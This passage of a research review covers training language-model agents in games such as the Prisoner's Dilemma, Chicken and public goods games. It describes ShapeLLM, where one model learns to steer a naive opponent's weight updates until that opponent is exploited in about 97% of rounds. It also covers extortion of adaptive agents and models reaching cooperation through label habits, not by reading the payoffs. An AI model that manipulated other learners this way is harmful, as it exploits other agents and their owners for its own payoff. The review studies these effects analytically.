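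A more serious doubt is whether the method works on other models. Piche and colleagues tried Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the prompt and settings they had chosen for Qwen, and all three runs diverged. After about 400 training steps, the model's word choice became sharply more random and its answers became malformed. Since nobody adjusted the settings for Olmo, the runs don't show that Advantage Alignment cannot work on it. Still, Advantage Alignment has worked on only one model, which has 7 billion parameters, while selfish training made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models greedy without much tuning.

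All three games have two players. The formula extends easily to more players if B_t is replaced with the sum of all the other players' advantages, as Duque and colleagues do. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, uses the same form, though not with language models. However, the agent's history enters as a single sum, which does not show who was responsible for it. If one of two partners cheats the agent and the sum becomes negative, the extra term favours moves that hurt the two partners taken together, including the one who did nothing wrong. Groups can still learn to cooperate this way, as the small-network agents did in a seven-player game. But the update does not teach an agent to single out a cheat, and language models are likely to meet many settings where that matters.

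### Related methods not yet tried on language models

Apart from ShapeLLM, which works on a different principle, Piche and colleagues' method seems to be the only published opponent-aware objective for language models. Two papers from 2026 propose ways around its main assumptions, but both use small networks.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that Advantage Alignment needs the other player's rewards at every update, so an agent could not keep learning with it against a stranger. They instead trained a small network to act as the learning rule. After each match, it uses the agent's own payoffs and both players' observed moves to update the agent's strategy. Training the network also required other information about opponents, but using it afterwards does not. In a tournament against established opponent-shaping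 methods, it had the best average score, and it also did best in self-play.

The same rule would be difficult to use on a language model. In the matrix games that Lee and colleagues study, a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible pairs of moves in the previous round. A language model that negotiates in sentences has no short list of probabilities to adjust.

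Weis and colleagues dropped the extra term and trained small sequence models on their own payoff in a 100-round IPD. Like language models, these agents process the whole match history. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against a player whose probabilities of cooperating after each pair of moves were drawn at random. The agents learned to cooperate, but when the researchers removed the random players or told the agents in advance whom they were facing, the agents ended in mutual defection.

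Their explanation is that varied opponents force an agent to work out during the match whom it is playing and to adapt. Another agent can then push it into cooperating by making cooperation more rewarding. When two learners do this to each other, both become more cooperative.

The opponents here differ from those in the ablation where a selfish reward and a buffer of past opponents still produced greed, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Past versions of one agent that is turning greedy resemble one another, and few reward an agent for attending to what its opponent does. Random strategies vary far more, and many respond to what the agent does. Weis and colleagues think their approach suits large language models, which already adapt to what is in their prompt. This would be easy to check in the IPD by training a language model on its own payoff, with random strategies as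 opponents in half of its matches. It would be harder in a game like Trust-and-Split, which would first need a varied set of opponents that can talk.

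## Steering how the other player learns with ShapeLLM

Advantage Alignment relies on an assumption about how the other player responds to its rewards. With ShapeLLM, which Garcia Segura and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, an agent learns this from experience instead. One language model, the shaper, plays against a naive learner through several of the learner's updates. The shaper updates only afterward, using the rewards it received throughout that period. If its play in one match changes what the opponent learns, this affects the shaper's reward in later matches.

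### A trial of five matches

Training consists of trials, and each trial runs as follows:

1. The shaper and the opponent play a match of 20 rounds. Five copies of the match run in parallel, which gives 100 rounds of experience.
2. The opponent updates its weights on those rounds with PPO, to increase its own payoff in a single match.
3. The two play the next match, and the opponent updates again. This continues until they have played five matches.
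4. The shaper updates its weights, with its total payoff over the whole trial as the reward.

The shaper does not need access to the opponent's weights and, unlike LOLA, does not have to calculate how its own moves affect the opponent's update.

The longer horizon gives the shaper a reason to sacrifice points early. The next table illustrates this for the IPD, with invented cooperation rates for the opponent. In one case, the shaper always defects and the opponent gradually stops cooperating. In the other, the shaper cooperates 40% of the time after the opponent cooperates and never after the opponent defects, and the opponent gradually learns to cooperate.

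| Match | Opponent cooperates, shaper always defects | Shaper's points per round | Opponent cooperates, shaper sometimes reciprocates | Shaper's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3.40 | 80% | 3.08 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.80 | 85% | 3.21 |
| 3 | 40% | 2.20 | 90% | 3.34 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 95% | 3.47 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.30 | 100% | 3.60 |
| Average | | 2.26 | | 3.34 |

A player that updates on the first match alone would learn to defect, because defecting earns 3.40 in that match and reciprocating earns 3.08. Over the whole trial, reciprocating earns about one point a round more than defecting. The outcome is still far from fair, since the opponent gets only 1.2 points a round by the fifth match.

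The opponent seems to keep its weights between trials, because Garcia Segura and colleagues describe it changing gradually throughout training and then test the two models as a pair. Training lasts 200 to 300 trials, so the opponent updates 1,000 to 1,500 times. In much of the earlier work, the opponent starts afresh in every trial, so the shaper has to learn to steer any new learner. A ShapeLLM shaper learns alongside one particular opponent, which is an easier task.

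### What the shaper sees

The shaper needs to know what has happened in the current match, which Garcia Segura et al. call history, and how the opponent's play has changed from match to match, which they call context. Without history, the shaper could not reward the opponent for cooperating, so the opponent would have no reason to learn to cooperate. Without context, the shaper could not tell whether it was ready to exploit the opponent or still needed to encourage it.

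Earlier methods relied on the network's design to store this information. M-FOS uses two agents, one that plays and another that chooses how the first will play in the next match. SHAPER combines them in a recurrent network, which takes recent moves as input and holds the context in an internal memory that carries over between steps and between matches. Most language models are transformers, which have no such memory and work only from the text they are given.

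ShapeLLM therefore puts both kinds of information in the shaper's prompt. The opponent's prompt contains only the payoffs and the last pair of moves. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of how many earlier rounds in the trial ended in each of the four outcomes, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count carries over between matches and resets with each trial. It stays about the same length, whereas a full record of moves would grow with every round.

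The count is a crude record of learning because it omits the order of moves. Suppose the shaper has defected throughout two matches, and the count shows 20 rounds in which the opponent cooperated and 20 in which it defected. The opponent may have switched from cooperating to defecting, or the reverse. The shaper has only the last pair of moves to help it guess which. But the count's four numbers add up to the number of rounds played, apart from rounds with illegal answers, so the shaper can work out roughly when the opponent will next update and when the trial will end.

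The extra information alone does not explain the results, because a naive learner with a running count of the current match still ended in mutual defection. According to a third-party summary of the conference version, shaping in the IPD failed when Garcia Segura and colleagues removed the shaper's context from earlier matches, whether or not they also removed the history.

### Exploiting a naive learner

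All the main experiments use Gemma-2-2b-it for both players. In three of the games, one player can gain at the other's expense. One is the standard IPD. In Matching Pennies, both players choose heads or tails, and the shaper wins a point from the opponent if the choices match and loses one if they differ. In Chicken, both players choose to swerve or go straight. They get 2 each if both swerve and −5 each if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3.

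After training, each pair played 100 matches of 20 rounds with fixed weights. The next table gives the average points per round in each game, including two cooperative games described below. The shaper's results come from five random seeds per game. The baseline of two naive learners used five seeds in the IPD and Matching Pennies and ten in the other games.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
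|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| IPD with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the IPD, the two scores are possible only if the shaper defected while the opponent cooperated in about 97% of rounds. The opponent would have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, more than it earned by learning.

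This is more severe than ordinary extortion, which still makes cooperation the victim's best reply. With these payoffs, a player can get at most 3.67 points a round if the other player gets at least 1. The shaper's score of 3.96 therefore means the opponent got less than 1 and was not making a best reply to the shaper's final behaviour. The shaper had led it into a habit that was bad for it.

The shaper's behaviour changed in three stages over training. Its cooperation rate started high and fell sharply. It then stayed steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally declined slowly until the shaper almost always defected.

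The earlier calculation about reciprocity suggests an explanation. The opponents do not discount later rounds within a match, so cooperating is in their interest as long as the shaper is at least 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate after they cooperate than after they defect. A shaper could keep this difference just above 33 points during the steady stage. Once the opponent has almost stopped defecting, it has very few defections to learn from, so the shaper can reduce its cooperation further without the opponent quickly learning to defect. This is only a plausible account, because Garcia Segura and colleagues do not report how the shaper responded to each kind of move.

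The exploitation might not last if the opponent kept learning. The scores hardly changed when the same pairs played matches of 50 and 100 rounds, but the agents' weights were fixed in those tests. An opponent that kept training against the finished shaper would still gain a point every time it defected, so it might slowly recover. The shaper might then cooperate more for a while, as it did with opponents that started out less cooperative.

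In Chicken, two naive learners always ended up with one going straight and the other swerving, and which player got the better role of going straight varied between runs. The shaper began going straight early in training. Under the game's payoffs, swerving is the better choice against a player that goes straight more than one time in seven, so the opponent learned to swerve through its selfish updates.

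The Matching Pennies result is the most striking of the three because a player that chooses heads or tails at random cannot lose on average. The pairs ended with both playing heads about half the time and both playing tails the other half, so the opponent varied its moves but the shaper could predict nearly all of them. This result calls for some caution because Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the opponent's learning rate to a tenth of its value in the other games. They did so because two naive learners at the higher rate settled on fixed moves instead of mixing them. A slower learner probably also takes longer to stop playing predictably.

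### Checks on the exploitation

The next table shows the results after Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the opponent or the prompt. The shaper's score comes first. The first three rows use different labels for the opponent's moves, which change how often the opponent initially plays the first action (cooperate, heads or swerve).

| Change | IPD | Matching Pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
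| Opponent starts near 75% | 3.99, 0.01 | 0.96, −0.96 | 3.00, 1.00 |
| Opponent starts near 50% | 3.95, 0.04 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| Opponent starts near 25% | 3.98, 0.07 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.95, 1.05 |
| Payoffs shown as a table | 3.50, 0.53 | 0.94, −0.94 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| Actions listed in reverse order | 3.99, 0.02 | 0.98, −0.98 | 2.77, 1.23 |

The shaper won by a wide margin every time. In the IPD, opponents that started out more cooperative earned slightly less, because the shaper could stop cooperating with them sooner.

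The checks show that someone who can tune the shaper against a given opponent will usually succeed, but they don't show that a finished shaper can exploit an opponent it has never met. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for every cell in the table and adjusted its settings for many of them. In the IPD, for example, the clipping range, which limits how far one PPO update can move the model, varied from 0.2 to 0.00001. When the actions were listed in reverse, both models chose the first action 99% of the time before training. Some IPD and Chicken runs then never tried anything else until Garcia Segura and colleagues added a temporary reward for varying the two legal moves. Even with that reward, one Chicken run in five ended with both players swerving.

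The opponents may also have been unusually easy to exploit because they responded weakly to defection. Before training, with each of the three pairs of IPD labels, the model was at least 75% likely to cooperate after a round in which it had cooperated and the other player had defected. The conference version reportedly finds the same effect with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but that is also a very small model.

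### Steering a naive learner towards cooperation

The same method produced cooperation in the Stag Hunt, with no change to the payoffs. Two naive learners usually both hunted hare, but every pair with a shaper ended up hunting stag, and both players got nearly the maximum of 4. The shaper can recover the points it loses by hunting stag alone at first, because once it hunts stag more than half the time, the opponent also scores more by hunting stag.

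For the cooperative version of the IPD, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, raising it from 3 to 6. This is equivalent to an intrinsic reward of 3 points for reaching the best joint outcome. The shaper then earns more by cooperating with a cooperator (6 points) than by exploiting it (4 points), while the opponent still gains a point in any round by defecting. All five runs reached mutual cooperation, in about 95% of rounds judging by the scores.

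This is the best evidence for shaping as a source of cooperation. Training on the joint score also produced cooperation, but it rewarded both agents for their combined result. Here, changing one agent's reward was enough to make an ordinary selfish learner cooperate, even though nobody controlled how that learner trained.

However, the outcome depends heavily on the shaper's reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, and report that the equilibrium moved to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. This is probably because defecting against a defector lowers the joint score, even though under the modified payoffs it earns the shaper one point more than cooperating.

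Shaping is therefore a way to increase whatever the shaper's reward measures. In the ordinary IPD, a selfish shaper does best by defecting against an opponent that always cooperates, and ShapeLLM nearly achieves this. An owner who cares only about their own agent's payoff has no reason to add the bonus for mutual cooperation.

### When both players are shapers

Every ShapeLLM experiment pairs one shaper with one naive learner, so it is unknown how two language models trained as shapers would affect each other. There also seems to be no later work on meta-learned shaping between language models, and the closest evidence comes from small networks.

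*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) studied shaping in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), using agents simple enough that their returns could be calculated exactly. Agents trained to shape naive learners learned to extort them. When two of these extortionists then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each was pushing the other to cooperate more. Agents that trained only with other shapers from the start kept defecting. With no naive learner to observe, they could not discover that their behaviour could change what another player learns. A mixed group of shapers and naive learners reached stable cooperation, and the same pattern appeared with larger recurrent networks.

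Cooperation between shapers may therefore depend on having naive learners to exploit during training. Companies would then find such cooperation hard to arrange, since each would have to train its agent against a suitable mixture of opponents. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, 2022) similarly reports that M-FOS agents exploit naive learners but reach the best joint outcome when they train against each other.

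Shapers trained only against naive learners may do poorly against each other. When Lee and colleagues paired copies of agents trained this way using M-FOS and SHAPER, the agents scored poorly in the IPD and in Chicken. In Chicken, they had learned to go straight, which works only if the other player swerves. ShapeLLM's shapers learned the same strategy, and two of them would get −5 each if neither swerved.

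Lee and colleagues' own method did better. Its agent got a naive learner to cooperate in 93% of rounds while cooperating in only 16% itself, but copies of the agent cooperated with each other in 93% of rounds. The method can therefore produce exploitation or cooperation, depending on the partner. However, whenever the agent trained against itself, Lee and colleagues rewarded both copies with the average of their scores, which directly rewards cooperation. The result is therefore not good evidence that selfish shapers will cooperate without a shared reward.

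An opponent may also try to exploit a shaper. LOLA can exploit naive learners, but *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) notes that there should be ways to exploit LOLA learners too, unless LOLA is an equilibrium strategy. A ShapeLLM shaper updates once per trial, so an opponent that planned over several trials could try to steer it.

### How far the results apply

Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model in games with two moves, each a single token. A larger model might be better at shaping or harder to shape, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Agents that can talk could make promises or threats, which might speed up shaping but would also give the opponent more evidence about what the shaper is doing.

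The opponent's training schedule is a more serious simplification. The opponent updates after every match, using a fixed algorithm and only data from matches against the shaper. A company that trains its agent on real interactions would probably update it less often and on data from many partners. If it updated once a day, 1,000 updates would take almost three years. An attacker could instead practise on a copy of the opponent, but this would work only if the shaper's skill carried over to the real opponent, which the experiments did not test.

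Data from other partners would also dilute the shaper's influence. Meulemans and colleagues show that when a learner updates on a batch of B matches, one move in one match has an effect on the update of roughly 1/B. But the changed opponent then appears in all B matches that follow. To credit the move correctly, the shaper has to count the later rewards from all of them:

credit = (1/B) × (rewards in the rest of this match + rewards in all later matches, summed over all B copies).

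In their experiments, an algorithm that ignored the parallel copies gave too much weight to the current match and did not learn to shape. Garcia Segura and colleagues do not describe a correction for this, and their shaper succeeded without one. With only five copies, the effect may have been strong enough to learn from. The correction would probably matter more against an opponent that learned from thousands of parallel matches.

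ShapeLLM works by changing the opponent's weights, so one defence is to stop updating an agent on its interactions, though this may not protect it completely. Weis and colleagues froze the weights of a small agent that had learned to adapt to its partner within a match, and a new agent trained against it learned to extort it by exploiting that adaptation. A deployed language model that adjusts to its partner over a long conversation might be steered in a similar way.

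## Transfer to other games, wordings and tasks

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far on the same game and wording used in training, so it is unclear what the agents learned. A model that cooperates in the IPD may have learned a rule, such as not exploiting a cooperator, or a habit that matches the rule in every training prompt, such as choosing the first option listed. The rule and the habit earn the same reward in training and lead to different choices only when the game, wording or task changes.

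Changes to the payoffs, the wording, the length of the record the agent sees, and the kind of task each require separate evidence of transfer.

| What changes | A habit that could pass for a rule | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Always cooperating | Games in which the rule favours defection |
| Labels and wording | Choosing a particular word, or the first option | The same game with the labels swapped or reordered |
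| Length of the record | Continuing whatever pattern fills the prompt | Short and long records of equally cooperative partners |
| Task is not a game | Preferring certain answers in any prompt | Less harm in the new task, and no change on neutral questions |

In every case the comparison should be with the same model before training, because many models cooperate to begin with.

### New payoffs

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* reports the main test of transfer to new payoffs. After training their models on the IPD alone, Tennant and colleagues had them play four other two-move games. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. In Chicken, the worst outcome follows if neither player swerves. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. In Defective Coordination, both players do best if both make the move that counts as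 defection.

Tennant and colleagues measured success by moral regret, the highest moral reward an agent could have earned minus the moral reward it did earn. An agent that follows its rule perfectly has a regret of zero. Points are a poor measure of success because the moral rewards are not designed to give the agent a high score.

The model trained on the Deontological reward, which penalizes defecting against a player who has just cooperated, also followed this norm in the other games. The Utilitarian model, trained on the sum of both players' payoffs, did not generalize as well. It kept cooperating in Defective Coordination, where defecting would have been better for both players.

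A model that always cooperates would produce both of these results, so they do not establish that one moral theory succeeded and the other failed. The table shows the two players' total payoff, which is what the Utilitarian reward measures. The Stag Hunt and Chicken payoffs are those that Garcia Segura and colleagues used. The payoffs for the last two games are invented for illustration. In Bach or Stravinsky, players who choose the same concert get 3 and 2. In Defective Coordination, two defectors get 4 each and two cooperators get 1 each. In both games, players who choose differently get nothing.

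| Game | Partner cooperates: total if the agent cooperates, defects | Partner defects: total if the agent cooperates, defects | Utilitarian regret from always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6, 4 | 4, 2 | None |
| Stag Hunt | 8, 3 | 3, 2 | None |
| Chicken | 4, 4 | 4, −10 | None |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5 when the partner chooses the other concert |
| Defective Coordination | 2, 0 | 0, 8 | 8 when the partner defects |

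Always cooperating is a perfect utilitarian strategy in the first three games, so success there doesn't show whether a model adds up the payoffs. Defective Coordination does test this. With its payoffs, an agent maximizing the expected total should defect unless it is more than 80% sure that its partner will cooperate. The Utilitarian model's behaviour in this game is therefore evidence that it had learned to cooperate rather than to raise the total.

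This is what one would expect from the training. In the IPD, cooperating always raises the players' combined payoff, and the payoff table in the prompt never varied, so a model would have earned the same reward whether or not it read the numbers. Varying the payoffs during training would reward reading them. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they wrote worked examples for many versions of each game.

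The Deontological model's success is limited evidence that it learned the norm. The penalty applies only to defection, so a model that always cooperates has zero Deontological regret in all five games, and these models had learned to cooperate in general during training. A better test would compare the trained and untrained models in rounds after a partner defects, when the norm allows either move.

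Carrying a norm into a new game is also not always desirable. If two agents in Defective Coordination start by cooperating and both follow the norm, neither may defect, because each has just seen the other cooperate. They stay at 1 point each when they could each get 4. In Bach or Stravinsky the norm hardly makes sense, because neither concert is the cooperative choice, so the researcher has to decide arbitrarily which label counts as cooperating. A low Deontological regret in these games shows that the model applied the norm, or behaved as if it did, where the norm no longer serves its purpose.

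An and Du, whose work on written dilemmas appears below, object that it is hard to show generalization with these tests because training took many steps and the test games are similar to the training games. The objection is fair, since all five games are presented as a small payoff table with two labelled moves, and a model could apply a habit tied to that format to all of them.

### New labels and new wording

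Tennant and colleagues also changed the action labels. They had trained the models with "action1" for cooperating and "action2" for defecting. The learned behaviour carried over to a new pair of labels, but not when they kept the original labels and swapped their meanings.

A model could have learned at least three different things that fit its training, and they make different predictions:

| What the model learned | New labels | Trained labels, meanings swapped |
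|---|---|---|
| To choose the move with the cooperative payoffs | Carries over | Carries over |
| To choose the word "action1" | Does not apply | Fails |
| To choose whichever label comes first | Carries over | Fails, if the labels stay in the same order |
| What Tennant and colleagues found | Carried over | Failed |

A preference for the first label is the only single explanation that fits both results, but a mixture could also fit them. A model might strongly favor "action1" and, when that label is absent, fall back on a cooperative tendency it had before training. Neither explanation involves the model using the payoffs. The tests also include reordered payoff tables and reworded versions of the dilemma. Tennant and colleagues caution that the models may have learned only the order of the labels.

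The training code could easily prevent this by assigning the labels and their order at random in every match. A habit of choosing a particular label or position would then earn no more than chance, and the model would have to work out from the payoffs what each label meant. Swapping the labels for a whole training run, as Tennant and colleagues did, is not enough, because each model still sees only one assignment.

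Labels matter even more when they are ordinary words. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, first released in April 2026, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the presentation of a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma one element at a time, using models with no special training for it. They first removed a sentence that stated the game's equilibrium, which made little difference. They then removed the game's name and presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

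| Model | Named game | Neutral task, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Neutral task, "Circle" and "Square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated every time when one of the moves was called "Cooperate", and otherwise played a noisy mixture of moves. Multiplying the payoffs by two and adding one changed little, so these models were not responding to the size of the numbers. The smallest model defected when the game was named but not when the same payoffs came without the name, which suggests that it had recognized a famous problem and recalled the standard answer.

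The models did not become good strategists when the wording was neutral. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 random games with two moves each, always called "Circle" and "Square". In the six games that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Across all 48 games, Qwen2.5 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama-3 70B in none. In the named Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3 70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting when the prompt told it to think step by step.

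To find the source of the effect inside Llama-3 8B, the researchers estimated which move the model would choose if it stopped after each of its 32 layers. The estimates favoured defection for roughly the first three quarters of the network. The estimated probability of cooperating then rose steeply to 95%, before the last layer lowered it to 39%. When the moves were named "Circle" and "Square", this late rise disappeared, and the model's final preference followed whichever move was more common in the prompt's history.

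This supports the decision by Piche and colleagues, and by Tennant and colleagues, to train with neutral labels. Had they used "Cooperate" and "Defect", a high cooperation rate might have reflected the word alone. But after training, a company's agent will meet actions with ordinary names, such as "honour the agreement" or "share the data". An agent that learned to retaliate against a cheat when the actions were called A and B might go back to cooperating when retaliation has an unpleasant name. Nobody seems to have tested a dilemma-trained model in this way, although it would require only a change to the prompt.

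Training itself can be sensitive too, as Olmo3's failure with the prompt and settings chosen for Qwen suggests.

### Longer histories

The training matches in these studies were short, but deployed agents may deal with the same partner hundreds of times. In theory, a longer record should make cooperation easier, because it helps an agent tell a partner who cheats from one who made a mistake.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that it often does the opposite for untrained models. They had copies of seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the prompt contained, from none to 80. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, both players claim a sum of money, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut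 the other slightly. In the Trust Game, one player can hand over money, which grows, and has to rely on the other to return some of it. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and told the models to maximize their long-term total.

With no record of earlier rounds, most models defected most of the time. Seeing one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but cooperation often fell as the record grew. The table shows examples, as percentages of cooperative moves.

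| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75 | 23 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, public goods | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3 12B, Trust Game | 51 | 32 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B, Trust Game | 38 | 39 | 35 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of their 28 combinations of model and game as suffering from this decline. Their criterion is somewhat broad, because it includes every combination in which cooperation did not stay at or above 95%, even the one in the last row of the table, where it fell by only three points. Still, many of the declines are very large, and the same model can differ between games. GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating in one game, but its cooperation collapsed in another.

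Part of the explanation may be that a longer history is more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose two players both intend to cooperate, but 1% of their moves are accidental defections. A player who sees the last two rounds will find a defection about 4% of the time, and one who sees the last 80 rounds will find one about 80% of the time. With the longer history, a model that becomes less cooperative whenever it sees a defection will be suspicious most of the time, and each time it retaliates, it adds a defection that stays visible for another 80 rounds. A better reasoner would notice that a partner who defected once in 80 rounds is very reliable.

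Liu and colleagues tested whether the decline in cooperation came from the content of the record or only from its length. They kept 80 rounds in the Trust Game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested this way, so length alone does not explain the decline. They also paired players who saw two rounds with players who saw 80. In the Trust Game, the player with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 points for Llama-4 Scout.

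Written reasoning tended to worsen the decline in cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3 70B with an 80-round record cooperated in every round of one game when it answered directly, and in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. As the record grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer in the reasoning texts, while words of suspicion stayed about as common.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on reasoning from the public goods game, keeping only examples that looked ahead to later rounds. This was supervised training on examples, with no reward. Its effect on play with an 80-round record reached games that the examples did not cover:

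| Game | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (in the examples) | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust Game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The labels for the moves differ between these games, so the model cannot have been repeating a memorized answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned a way of reasoning that carries over, but the result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that it learned to cooperate in anything resembling a dilemma. Such a model would also reach 100% cooperation with its own copies. Although the training examples were selected for their style of reasoning and not for the move chosen, 98% of them ended in cooperation. A few matches against a constant defector would help to decide between the two explanations, because an agent that looks ahead should cooperate with a partner who reciprocates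 and stop cooperating with one who never will. Without those matches, the fine-tuned model could still be as easy to exploit as the agents trained on a joint score.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant also affects how it responds to a long record of past rounds. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) compared 21 released models, from seven families at three stages of training: the base model, trained only to predict text; the model after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations; and the model after further optimization for preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds, with 84 sets of payoffs across the games. The prompt showed either the last two rounds or the last 40.

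| | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cooperation when 40 rounds are visible instead of 2 (points) | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |
| Families in which cooperation fell | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, 40 rounds visible | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |
| Contributions in public goods games, 40 rounds visible | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |

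The first two rows average over the six games with two possible moves, and the ranges in the other rows cover different payoffs. Most of the extra decline was present after training on demonstrations, before reinforcement learning, which developers usually blame or credit for changes in a model's character. The further drop in the last stage could be chance, since it is small given the differences between families.

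The base models' higher cooperation rates may not mean that they are more cooperative. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated in 53–54% of rounds whether a cooperating player gave up almost as much as the others gained or much less. That is about the rate expected from choosing at random, regardless of payoffs. Training may therefore have taught the models to attend to the payoffs and the record, with less cooperation as a side effect. In other games, however, base models cooperated 70–81% of the time when one volunteer was enough to help everyone, which is evidence against this explanation. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the trained models made higher, more cooperative claims than the base models, contrary to the overall pattern.

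Tests of transfer that use single decisions are a poor guide to how a model behaves once partners start responding. In one-shot public goods games, models from the last stage of training contributed almost 9 percentage points more often than those trained only on demonstrations, but in repeated play with a 40-round record they contributed about 1 point less often. In the game that needs a single volunteer, they went from volunteering 3 points more often to 7 points less often, and the change was in this direction in all seven families.

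In the other test, the researchers showed the models the past record of a public goods game and told them that the current round was the last. A selfish player should ignore the record, since withholding always brings a gain. But showing it lowered contributions by 16 points after training on demonstrations and by 12 after the final training stage, though the second figure varied widely between families. The models seem to react to how others have treated them even when the reaction can't influence anyone, as people often do.

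No study seems to have measured how record length affects models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. All of these models started from the kind of post-trained checkpoint that reacted most strongly in these comparisons. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran longer test matches, but these didn't test the effect of record length because the prompts hardly grew with the match. Keeping the record short in this way may be a sensible precaution, but it leaves the agent unable to recognize a partner who cheats once every ten rounds.

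Piche and colleagues' agents are more sensitive to match length, because their prompts contain the whole match. The extra term in Advantage Alignment gives old rounds less weight. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the IPD, a round's weight falls to about 35% after ten rounds and about 1% after 40. A model that had learned this weighting would largely ignore old defections. But the training matches had only ten rounds, so the model was never trained to respond to a defection 40 rounds ago. It might extend the learned weighting to older rounds, or it might fall back on the behaviour of its starting checkpoint.

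### Tasks that are not games

Researchers train language models on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma in the hope of making them more considerate in general. Testing this means checking whether a trained model behaves better in tasks that contain no payoff table, and whether its answers stay the same where no one's interests are involved.

Tennant and colleagues tested whether training had taught the model a preference about labels, using three prompts that involve no dilemma but still ask it to choose between labelled actions. A trained model that favours the label that meant cooperation during training has learned a preference about labels rather than become kinder. However, the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which labels the prompts used. If they were the training labels, the result could come from a preference for one word, whereas if they were new, it would suggest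 a habit of choosing by order. The check therefore can't remove the doubt that the label swap raised.

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a much stronger claim for transfer. It reports that language models fine-tuned with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games, with no moral language in the training, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content. This happened only when the models trained on repeated public goods games, not on two-player games of reciprocity, and when the complexity of the training environment matched the model's capability.

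Only the abstract seems to be publicly available, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. "Up to" 35% is the best case, and the abstract doesn't give the average, the number of harmful actions before training, or which models were used. A model that takes fewer actions of every kind will also take fewer harmful ones, so it would help to know whether it still completed its tasks.

The failure of the two-player games may be the more important half of the finding, because most of the training described in this report used such games. If the finding holds, we should not expect the moral models trained on the IPD to behave better elsewhere. The abstract doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that a model in a two-player game can earn the full moral reward by copying the other player or always picking one label. A public goods game with several players has no single partner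 to copy, and a contribution helps everyone at once, so a model may have to learn something closer to concern for the group. *The Memory Curse* also found wide transfer after training on a public goods game, though Liu and colleagues tried no other game for comparison and their training used no reward. Yves's project also trains on public goods games but has so far not achieved wide transfer.

Agents that behave well in a new task can still misbehave under adversarial instructions. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, reports that training with moral rewards reduced this misbehaviour but did not remove it.

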